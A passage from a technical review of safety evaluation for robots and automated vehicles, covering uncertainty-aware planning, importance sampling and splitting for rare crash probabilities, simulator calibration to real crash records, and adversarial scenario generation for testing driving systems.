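Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantees. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails, so the dangerous steps could all be among those where the error exceeds it. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem allows such errors in 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and this limit holds with a probability of only 75%.

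| Method | What it can correct | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging an ensemble (PETS) | Chance errors of a single model | Errors shared by all the models | Several times the computation |
| Penalising uncertainty (MOPO, MOReL, UNISafe) | A planner's preference for poorly understood actions | Hazards that all the models predict to be safe | Good actions rejected, tasks unfinished |
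| Online correction (Cao and Bansal) | Shared errors that show up in live observations | Hazards that arrive with the first visible error | About twice the computing time per step, some tasks unfinished |

These methods could work together, since pessimism applies before the robot enters an unfamiliar situation and online correction applies when a familiar-looking situation turns out differently than predicted. None of these studies tested the combination.

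### The price of caution

If each familiar transition has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the disagreement threshold, a task with 100 such transitions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Seo and colleagues partly address this by calibrating on whole recordings instead of single steps.

Pessimism also reduces performance when the recordings lack variety. On recordings from a half-trained walking robot, MOPO scored 18, compared with 81 for a method that keeps close to the recorded actions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the recorded actions varied too little for the model to generalise. Logs of careful human driving may have the same problem.

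Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because the robot stays intact and can continue. That is reasonable for a robot arm working beside a vase, but a car that stops in a motorway lane whenever its models disagree creates a new danger. Its developers would therefore have to count unnecessary stops as possible harms.

### Calibrating the plans that the planner chooses

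The optimizer's curse comes from random errors, but even without such errors, a model that is calibrated across all plans can understate the risk of the chosen ones. Suppose a model predicts a 2% crash risk for each of 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are cautious, with a true risk of 1%, and 100 are aggressive, with a true risk of 11%. Carrying out all 1,000 would cause 20 crashes on average, as predicted. But the aggressive plans make faster progress, so a planner that uses the model's equal risk estimates will choose them, and 11% of its chosen plans will end in a crash.

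All four of Wang's models passed a standard calibration check on their prediction errors, but planning with the ensemble led to collisions in 38% of runs, compared with 12% to 18% for the other three.

Developers can check for this by comparing predicted and actual crashes over only the plans the planner carries out. In the example, 100 chosen plans would have 2 predicted crashes and about 11 real ones. At a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000, the same comparison would take 20,000 plans, and most developers would have to run it in a simulator. MOReL's comparison of pessimistic and real values is a check of this kind because it follows the policies that training produced. However, it measured total reward, not the risk of rare events.

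The check also has to be repeated whenever the planner changes. A stronger penalty, a wider search or a new safety filter leads to different plans, and the old calibration data may not cover them. Cao and Bansal point out that their guarantee can fail this way. It depends on new runs resembling the calibration recordings, but once the filter intervenes, the robot performs recovery actions that those recordings may not contain.

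## Simulation studies: estimating small crash probabilities with importance sampling

A simulator can carry out a planner's chosen plans without hurting anyone, but plain simulation, which runs ordinary traffic and counts the crashes, is slow when crashes are rare. If each run has crash probability $P$, the share of $N$ independent runs that crash has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}$$

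Estimating a crash probability with a 10% error requires about 100 crashes in the simulated runs. If the probability is one in a million per run, that takes 100 million runs, or 190 years of simulated driving at one minute per run. Simulation avoids the billions of miles of road testing that RAND calculated, but almost all the computation goes to uneventful trips.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in the simulator, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change.

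### Weighting the runs

Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, such as the gap that another car leaves when it cuts in. Its probability density in ordinary traffic is $p(x)$, and $C(x)$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by another density $q(x)$, the proposal distribution, leaves the crash probability unchanged:

$$P=\int C(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int C(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

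The last integral is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so the developer can draw from $q$ and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The estimator $\hat P$ is unbiased, meaning its expected value is $P$, as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to every crash that could happen under $p$.

Suppose 1 cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, 10% of those end in a crash, and cut-ins with wider gaps never do. The true risk is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. If the developer gives half of the 1,000 runs a short gap, about 50 will crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true risk.

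The ideal proposal contains only crashes, in their natural proportions:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{C(x)\,p(x)}{P}$$

Every run drawn from $q^*$ would crash and have a weight of exactly $P$, so a single run would give the answer with no error. But calculating that weight requires already knowing $P$, and drawing from $q^*$ requires knowing in advance which situations end in a crash. Practical methods use a proposal that approximates $q^*$.

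Even a rough approximation can save a great deal of work. Let $x$ be a standard normal variable (average 0, standard deviation 1) and count any value above 4.75 as a crash, which has a probability of about one in a million. Under a proposal centred at 4.75 with the same spread, half the draws are crashes, and a draw at exactly 4.75 counts as only 1/79,000 of one. The relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{E_q[C\,w^2]}{P^2}-1\right)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{5.4}{N}}$$

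About 540 draws therefore give a 10% error, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

### A second danger that the proposal misses

Now suppose that values below −4.75 are just as dangerous, so the true risk is two in a million. For a car, the two regions might represent a vehicle cutting in too closely ahead and another approaching too fast from behind. With the proposal still centred at 4.75, the chance that a draw falls below −4.75 is about 1 in $10^{21}$. The 540 draws will almost surely include none, so the estimate will be about one in a million, half the true risk, with an error bar of 10%.

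The output doesn't reveal the mistake, because the error bar is computed from the same draws. A million more draws would only narrow the error bar around the wrong answer. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, but only because the one draw in $10^{21}$ that lands in the lower region would have a weight of hundreds of trillions. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As the events become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the measured error grows much more slowly.

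Anyone who knows about the second danger can easily get the right answer, again with about 540 draws, by drawing half the values from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 and half from one centred at −4.75. This fix depends on knowing where the dangers are, and in driving nobody has a complete list of the ways to crash.

### Two ways to search for crashes

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by starting with ordinary traffic and moving towards danger in stages:

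1. Draw situations from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by a continuous measure of safety, such as the smallest gap between cars, and keep the most dangerous 10%.
3. Weight each of those by $p(x)/q(x)$, and choose the new proposal that makes the weighted set most probable.
4. Repeat until the most dangerous 10% are all crashes, then draw a fresh sample from the final proposal to estimate the risk.

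If $\theta$ stands for the proposal's adjustable parameters, the third step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}}w(x_i)\ln q_\theta(x_i)$$

This brings the proposal as close to the ideal one for the current level of danger as its chosen form allows. In the example with one danger region, a normal proposal with a fixed spread and many draws would move its centre from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, 4.8 and finally 4.9.

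Multilevel splitting leaves the traffic distribution alone and breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a probability of one in a million, it can use six levels, each reached by a tenth of the runs that reached the one before:

$$P=0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-6}$$

For the normal variable, the levels would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. For a car, they might be shrinking gaps to the nearest vehicle, ending in a collision. The software starts 5,400 runs, of which about 540 reach the first level. It copies each of those about ten times at that point and continues the copies with fresh randomness. After six rounds, it estimates the crash probability by multiplying the six observed shares of runs that reached the next level. If the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be about $6\times9/N$ for $N$ runs per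 level, so 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, would give a 10% error. The real error is larger because copies of the same run share a past.

The cross-entropy method and splitting can both miss a danger. Arief and colleagues tested them on a two-dimensional problem with two danger regions and probabilities as low as 4 in $10^{24}$. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, usually with a reported relative error under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two normals, but choosing two requires some idea of the number of regions.

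### The first driving studies

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied the cross-entropy method to simulations of cars cutting in ahead of an automated one. They fitted distributions to the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap it left and the time to collision, using 403,581 lane changes recorded during everyday driving in Michigan. The automated car was a simple model with cruise control and emergency braking. They simulated conflicts (in which the cars came too close), crashes, and moderate-to-fatal injuries.

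| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Simulated driving needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

These ratios overstate what importance sampling contributed, because the simulation also skipped the 7.6 miles of ordinary driving between relevant lane changes. For conflicts, importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Skipping the ordinary driving accounts for the rest of the ratio. Importance sampling probably contributed more for crashes, which are much rarer.

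*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system, including a neural network that drove from computer-generated camera images. The tested car shared a simulated 2 km stretch of California highway with five other cars, which were controlled by networks that imitated recorded human drivers. The random inputs included the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the network controlling the other cars. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small fraction of a second. The cross-entropy method shifted sampling toward scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

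That gain is far smaller than the factor of 180,000 in the normal example, partly because of the number of inputs. Weights multiply across inputs, so small unhelpful changes compound. If a proposal shifts each of 404 independent normal inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the shifts don't affect the crash risk, the estimate needs about $e^{404\times0.01}\approx57$ times as many draws. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far their proposal could move, partly to keep the weights stable. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a proposal can hit the rare event more often than plain simulation and still give a worse estimate.

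The search for a proposal also takes runs. In a test with a simpler driving program that used no camera, it took 500,000. Another 100,000 runs then put the probability of the rarest event at 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. Plain simulation with 1.3 million runs gave 12 in a million, with a standard error of 3. By the formula for plain simulation, 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6, so plain simulation would have been more precise for the same total number of runs. In the camera-based test, the search took only 20,000 runs. The standard error was less than half that of plain simulation for the three rarest of four danger levels, but slightly higher for the fourth.

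The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. They were below the plain estimates in seven of eight comparisons across the two driving programs, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons share data, so this pattern could be due to chance, but a proposal distribution that undersamples some dangers would also produce it.

### From one manoeuvre to whole traffic

Later studies looked for better ways to choose the proposal. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) grouped drivers who cut in by eight styles, such as fast and close, and searched for the most dangerous style. This was 33% faster than the cross-entropy method, and it also shows which behaviour causes the crashes. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, from 2021, altered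 the behaviour of surrounding cars in simulated highway traffic and reduced the testing needed by several orders of magnitude.

The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre has extended that approach to city streets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, calculate a weight for a whole trip by multiplying the ratios for every time step $k$:

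$$w=\prod_k\frac{p(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation and $u_k$ the other road users' actions. At each dangerous moment, the software alters only the vehicle that poses the greatest threat. All other vehicles behave naturally, so most of the ratios are 1 and the weights stay manageable. The software identifies the threat by multiplying how likely each manoeuvre is by how likely it is to cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. It may therefore not raise the probability of a mistake that only the tested car's software would make, and the test can easily miss it.

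*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu et al., 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation would need about 33,000 miles to estimate a rate this high with 10% error, and 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The study did not test how well the method works at that lower crash rate.

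Developers have also begun to use these searches on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a self-driving truck in which another vehicle cut in while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Two learned search methods found failures where plain simulation found none. Engineers can work on fixing the failures a search finds, but estimating risk also requires correct weights and good coverage of the other ways to fail. Researchers have since adapted importance sampling to AI agents, for example in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

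### Guarding against missed dangers

A more flexible proposal can address the two-region problem. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. It can also run in reverse, so it gives the exact density that the weights require. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches in the simple distribution, where a proposal can reach two separate failure regions without drawing many samples from the safe area between them. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows for problems whose failure regions are unknown beforehand. Flexible proposals are less likely to miss a failure region, but they still can.

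Deep-PrAE, proposed by Arief and colleagues, instead calculates an upper bound by counting untested situations as dangerous unless there is a reason to think they are safe. It infers safety by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a situation is dangerous, every situation at least as extreme in all respects is dangerous too. Anything milder in all respects than a situation that tested safe must then also be safe. For example, if a car stops in time when the driver ahead brakes hard and its own brakes respond slowly, it will also stop in time when the driver ahead brakes gently and its own brakes respond quickly.

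The method has two stages. In the first, the software simulates a set of situations, trains a neural network to separate dangerous ones from safe ones, and shifts the network's threshold until the area it marks as safe contains only situations that the assumption proves safe. The rest, $\bar S$, must then include the whole true danger region $S$, so

$$P(S)\le P(\bar S)$$

In the second stage, the method uses an optimiser to find the most probable situation in each part of $\bar S$, places a normal distribution on each of these situations, and uses the mixture as the proposal for estimating $P(\bar S)$. The boundary of $\bar S$ is known exactly, so the optimiser can search the entire region, which is impossible for the unknown region $S$.

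The developer can apply the same idea by hand to the normal example. Suppose they have found the danger above 4.75, but the lowest value they tested, −3, was safe. Everything below −3 then counts as dangerous and adds 1,350 in a million to the bound. This is far too high, but it shows that half the range is untested. If a test at −4.5 is also safe, the lower side adds only 3.4 in a million, and the whole bound is about 4.4 in a million, compared with the true risk of 2 in a million.

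In the two-dimensional test, Deep-PrAE's bounds always contained the true value, even though its first stage used samples from the version of the cross-entropy method that had missed a region. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following a human driver who changed acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. With the neural network, the mixture needed only 42 normal distributions, compared with 5,644 for a bound drawn directly around the safe samples. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million would take about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

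The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption, which driving can violate. A harsh cut-in may trigger emergency braking early, while a slightly gentler one triggers it too late. Arief and colleagues describe even their car-following example as only close to monotonic. With many inputs, it may also be unclear which direction is more extreme.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops guarantees for a limited number of runs, using inequalities that cap the chance of a large error. Standard versions of these inequalities require an upper limit on the weights. In the two-region example, weights can exceed 500 trillion, so the guaranteed error range would be too wide to use. Developers could still tell from its width that the estimate is unreliable, which they couldn't tell from the ordinary error bar.

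### An AI model that only chooses which runs to continue

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues found a way to use a learned dynamics model for rare events without relying on its forecasts of extremes. They estimated how often week-long heatwaves of various strengths occur in France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. PlaSim needs little enough compute to run 50,000 times, so they could check their estimates.

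The method is a form of splitting. It starts 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July, aiming for a heatwave in the first week of August, and pauses them every five days. At each pause, an AI emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim output makes 100 quick forecasts from each run. The average forecast temperature for the target week is the run's score. At the later pauses, the software copies runs with high scores, stops runs with low ones, and slightly alters the copies so they diverge. PlaSim then continues the surviving runs, so every heatwave the method counts is simulated by the physics-based model.

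The weights cancel the selection. If $\theta$ is a run's score and $c$ sets the strength of selection, then, apart from a factor shared by all runs,

$$\underbrace{e^{c\theta}}_{\text{expected copies}}\times\underbrace{e^{-c\theta}}_{\text{weight of each copy}}=1$$

If the emulator wrongly forecasts extreme heat for a run that will stay cool, the software might make three copies of the run instead of keeping one. Each copy counts a third as much, so the mistake wastes computing time but does not bias the estimate.

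| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim alone | 50,000 | Reference |
| PlaSim alone | 400 | Accurate up to about a 1-in-50-year heatwave |
| Splitting, scored by current temperature | 400 | Temperatures level off beyond about 1 in 100 years |
| AI emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for heatwaves expected once in decades |
| Splitting, scored by the emulator | 400 | Accurate up to about 1 in 50,000 years |

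For a 1-in-10,000-year heatwave in the Midwest, the emulator-guided method was more than 100 times as efficient as PlaSim alone. In France, the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to sampling error.

Splitting by current temperature uses the same kind of weights and is also unbiased in theory, but it produced a false upper limit on heatwaves. Current temperature is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks away, so the method stopped the runs that would have become the hottest. The weights remove bias when estimates are averaged over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate can still be too low if the score is a poor predictor of which runs will become extreme. The emulator therefore has to rank the runs reasonably well, even if it gets the size of an extreme wrong.

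A learned driving model could likewise be used to choose which runs of a trusted simulator to copy. But driving has no equivalent of PlaSim's physics for how people behave.

### Precise estimates from an optimistic simulator

Importance sampling estimates the crash probability in the simulator. Its total error has two parts:

$$\hat P-P_{\text{real}}=(\hat P-P_{\text{sim}})+(P_{\text{sim}}-P_{\text{real}})$$

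Better sampling shrinks only the first part. If the simulated traffic is too safe, a more efficient method gives a more precise underestimate.

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same model of an automated car in two kinds of simulated traffic, in runs of 400 metres. In SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, the car never crashed, so its estimated risk was zero. In traffic fitted to recorded driving, it crashed 276 times, or 5.5 times per 100,000 runs. No sampling method could have found those crashes in SUMO, because SUMO is designed to be free of accidents.

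Smaller errors in a model can matter almost as much, because they can greatly change the probability of a rare event. In the normal example, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding 4.75 is nearly eight times as high, although ordinary values look much the same. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted their data on time to collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. The Pareto has a heavier tail, so it would probably have produced more dangerous cut-ins and a higher crash rate. Their narrow error bars don't include the uncertainty about which distribution is right.

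Estimating a crash rate reliably also requires representative traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator behind the Mcity study, notes that a fixed list of test scenarios can't give a reliable rate because the scenarios don't occur in their natural proportions. O'Kelly and colleagues say their method is most useful when the assumed traffic is accurate, though it can still find dangerous situations when it is not.

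### Fitting simulated traffic to real crashes

Developers can compare a simulator with crash records, which are plentiful for human drivers. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) introduced NeuralNDE, an early learned traffic model built to match these records. Some of its data came from a busy Michigan roundabout where researchers had mounted sensors on light poles (University of Michigan, 2023). Its neural network takes the recent movements of all road users as input and predicts their next actions together.

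The network was accurate in normal traffic, but it produced far too many crashes because it was trained on few dangerous moments and predicted them poorly. SUMO has the opposite error. NeuralNDE corrects the excess with a "conflict critic", which checks the predicted movements for possible collisions. It lets a dangerous movement go ahead with a set probability and otherwise steers the vehicles towards safer behaviour. For example, if the network generated 50 times too many crashes, letting 1 in 50 proceed would restore the right number.

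With this correction, the simulated traffic matched real figures for crash rate, crash type, crash severity and near misses. The crash rate match is the weakest evidence of realism, because the acceptance probability can produce it directly. Near misses and severity are more informative, because a single overall probability could not also make them match.

The Mcity simulator creates crashes by adding human error. At each step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues then adjust how often each type of error occurs, using the approximation

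$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the simulated frequency of crash type $k$, $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error type $i$, and $I_i$ is the factor that scales that error. They choose factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the simulated crash-type frequencies as close as possible to the real ones, rerun the simulation, and repeat.

The simulated crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), explains that the calibration used five years of the same records to match the rate, types and locations of crashes. The agreement therefore shows mainly that the calibration worked, although Liu and colleagues say it confirms that the simulation is faithful.

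A simulation that matches human crashes also leaves out part of the risk from a driverless car. The Mcity tests gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so they could not include crashes caused by a missed pedestrian or a misread camera image. People may also react differently to a car that brakes or hesitates in unfamiliar ways, and records of crashes between human drivers contain little information about those reactions.

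Researchers are now trying to make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations distort how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often different situations occur. It uses real crashes to guide how simulated road users form an intention, notice the risk, react and collide.

A stronger check would be to calibrate a simulator on one city's crashes and use it to predict another city's crash rate. Measuring the second city's rate to within 20% would take about 96 crashes, or 32 million miles of human driving at 3 crashes per million miles. Existing police records could cover that much driving.

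## Adversarial scenario generation: searching for crashes in driving

Developers need examples of crashes to fix a driving system, because a crash rate only measures how dangerous the system is. Adversarial scenario generation finds these examples by searching for traffic that makes the system fail, instead of waiting for such traffic to occur.

A search can show that a system can fail, but not how often it will. Suppose program A has one weakness that causes a crash in 1 trip in 100,000, while program B has 50 weaknesses that together cause a crash in 1 trip in 10 million. A search will probably find more kinds of crash in B, although A crashes 100 times as often. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that search methods can handle much larger systems than exhaustive proofs can, but generally can't prove that a system has no failures, even when they find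 none.

### One cut-in, from recording to crash

Many searches start from an ordinary scene and change it step by step. Suppose a recording shows a vehicle moving into the lane 20 metres ahead of the tested car, with the gap closing at 3 metres per second. The tested car reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other vehicle's speed. If $g$ is the gap at the cut-in and $v$ the closing speed, the smallest gap between the cars is

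$$d_{\min}=g-0.5v-\frac{v^2}{12}$$

The table shows what happens as a search shortens the gap and raises the closing speed. For the likelihoods, we assume that gap and closing speed are independent and normally distributed. The gap has a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres, and the closing speed has a mean of 3 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s.

| Version | Gap at cut-in | Closing speed | Smallest gap | Smallest gap with instant braking | Likelihood relative to the recording |
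|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 20 m | 3 m/s | 17.8 m | 19.3 m | 1 |
| Altered | 12 m | 5 m/s | 7.4 m | 9.9 m | 0.30 |
| Altered further | 7 m | 7 m/s | Crash | 2.9 m | 0.027 |
| Altered too far | 3 m | 10 m/s | Crash | Crash | 0.0004 |

The 7-metre cut-in is useful to find because a quicker reaction would prevent the crash. A search that only minimises the distance between the cars may go on to the 3-metre cut-in, which is about 75 times less likely and which braking can't prevent. Neither crash alone gives the crash rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that end in a crash, here about 1 in 200 cut-ins.

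### What each search optimises

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. The software controls everything random in the simulator, such as sensor noise and other drivers' movements, and learns by trial and error which choices lead to a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_t\in E$$

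where $s$ is the state of the simulation, $a$ the software's choice at each step, and $E$ the set of failures. Lee and colleagues maximise probability because a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. In the cut-in example, this method would prefer a crash near 7 metres to the one at 3 metres.

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was to replace, searching for cases where only the new one failed. The same comparison could help check a software update for a car. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving. There, deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning with a neural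 network) found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the original tree search.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from recordings of real driving and changes how chosen vehicles steer and accelerate, looking for changes that make the tested system collide or depart from the human driver's path. The software has no access to the driving system's internals, so it tries a change, observes the path the system plans, and uses the result to pick the next change. The most efficient of its search algorithms needed 75 tries per scene. For a driving system called P3, the search raised the share of scenes with a collision from 8.5% to 32.0%.

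Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, use gradients, which indicate how a small change in a vehicle's steering or acceleration would affect its later distance from the tested car. They minimise

$$\mathcal C=\phi_{\text{tested}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{others}}+\gamma\,\phi_{\text{off-road}}$$

The first term is the average distance between the tested car and the nearest altered vehicle. The other terms penalise altered vehicles for getting too close to each other or leaving the road. The tested car reacts normally in the simulation, but the gradient calculation leaves out its reactions and uses only simple equations of vehicle motion. This reduces computation and allows the method to test driving systems that don't provide gradients. The method caused collisions with a 20% higher success rate than trial-and-error search.

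*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, which searches for crashes within a learned model of traffic. The model represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers. STRIVE adjusts these numbers for all the vehicles together, with a penalty for futures that are unlikely under the model. It made a rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of the scenes it altered, compared with 1.2% before the changes. It then searched for a path that would have avoided each crash, found one in 86.8% of cases and discarded the scenarios where it found none.

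### Unavoidable and implausible crashes

Searching for the most likely crashes doesn't guarantee useful ones, because some are entirely another driver's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method tends to produce unavoidable failures and to repeat the same few types. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a larger and more varied set of failures.

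AdvSim prevents unavoidable crashes by keeping altered vehicles from colliding with a car on the human driver's original path, so at least one safe path always exists. KING keeps a scenario for training only if a rule-based program can drive through it safely. But that program has information the tested car lacks. For instance, it can avoid a car hidden behind a van, while a system relying on cameras would have no warning. Such checks can therefore overstate how many crashes a better driving system would avoid.

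The learned traffic model makes STRIVE's scenes more realistic. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used only equations of vehicle motion, in scenes where both caused a crash. STRIVE's attacking vehicles accelerated about half as hard (0.98 versus 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% versus 16.5%).

Rempe and colleagues' traffic model had no collisions in its training data, so a strong penalty on unlikely behaviour made it difficult to produce a crash. They reduced the penalty to almost nothing for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the planner's car. The equations of motion still keep the other vehicle's path physically possible, but the learned model provides little evidence that a driver would behave that way, so the vehicle that causes the crash may be unrealistic even if the surrounding traffic is realistic.

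### Trajectories without sensor data

STRIVE gives the tested car the exact position of every vehicle, so it can't find crashes caused by a missed detection. AdvSim edits the recorded lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It erases each vehicle it moves, inserts it at its new position and removes whatever the vehicle now hides. In one system, the score for detecting vehicles fell from 81.7 to 72.7 in the altered scenes, a loss that a test of the planner alone would have missed.

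KING also tested a driving system that uses a camera and lidar, both simulated in CARLA. Video models can also generate camera images, and the Wisconsin team's model, which learned from accident footage, has turned STRIVE's trajectories into dashcam video. But a video model that underpredicts collisions might show the attacking vehicle slowing down or vanishing, so developers would need to check that each video still shows the collision that the trajectories specify.

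### Whether retraining makes ordinary driving safer

Wang, Pun and colleagues retrained P3 in two ways, with difficult real scenes or with scenes that AdvSim had generated.

| Training | Collisions in real scenes | Collisions in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| With difficult real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| With generated scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Generated scenes helped most in other generated scenes, but they did no better than difficult real scenes at preventing collisions in real ones. The test had 409 scenes, so P3's collisions in real scenes fell from about 35 to 30, which could easily be chance. These percentages also aren't crash rates for driving on the road, because the researchers chose scenes with close interactions and the other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting to P3.

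Scenes that make one driving system crash may not make another crash. Scenes designed to defeat a system called PLT caused collisions in 31.6% of tests on PLT but only 13.1% of tests on another system, P3. Scenes designed against a simple imitation system gave P3 a collision rate of 6.8%, lower than its 8.5% in unaltered scenes. This limited transfer is acceptable when the goal is to find one system's faults, but developers need to repeat the search after retraining because the new version may have different faults.

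In STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues adjusted their planner's settings using ordinary and generated scenes together, then tested it on held-out scenes. The collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. The remaining collisions in generated scenes were also faster, averaging 13.9 m/s, up from 10.5 m/s. The researchers then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous moments, with a learned classifier to switch between the two sets. This returned the collision rate in ordinary scenes to 4.6%, no better than before, and gave a rate of 54.3% in generated scenes.

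Retraining on KING's scenarios reduced a driving system's collisions both in new KING scenarios and in CARLA's hand-crafted ones. The hand-crafted scenarios are the better test because they came from a different source, though they aren't natural traffic. In the more recent AD-R1 study (2025 and 2026), training partly on invented failures only slightly lowered the collision rate in scenes from real recordings. Retraining on generated scenes clearly helps against similar scenes, but the evidence that it prevents naturally occurring crashes is weak.

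### Adversarial traffic that keeps its probabilities

Developers could measure how retraining changes a system's crash rate by testing both versions in simulated adversarial traffic. If the simulator records how much more likely it made each dangerous manoeuvre, importance sampling can convert the crashes into a rate for ordinary traffic. A University of Michigan group used this method in 2021, with hand-written rules to choose which vehicles to alter and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced those rules with a neural network.

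Training the network was difficult because of the "curse of rarity". Most moments of driving contain little or no information about crashes, so the useful examples get lost among the rest, and a larger dataset has the same problem. Rempe and colleagues point out that crashes become rarer as driving systems improve, which makes the problem worse.

Dense reinforcement learning removes the uninformative moments from training. At each 0.1-second step, the software estimates whether a crash could soon follow, then deletes the steps where one couldn't and connects the rest. In one example, a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake. Another vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and collided with the tested car. Deleting the 28 uneventful steps between the two manoeuvres lets the network learn how the cut-in contributed to the crash.

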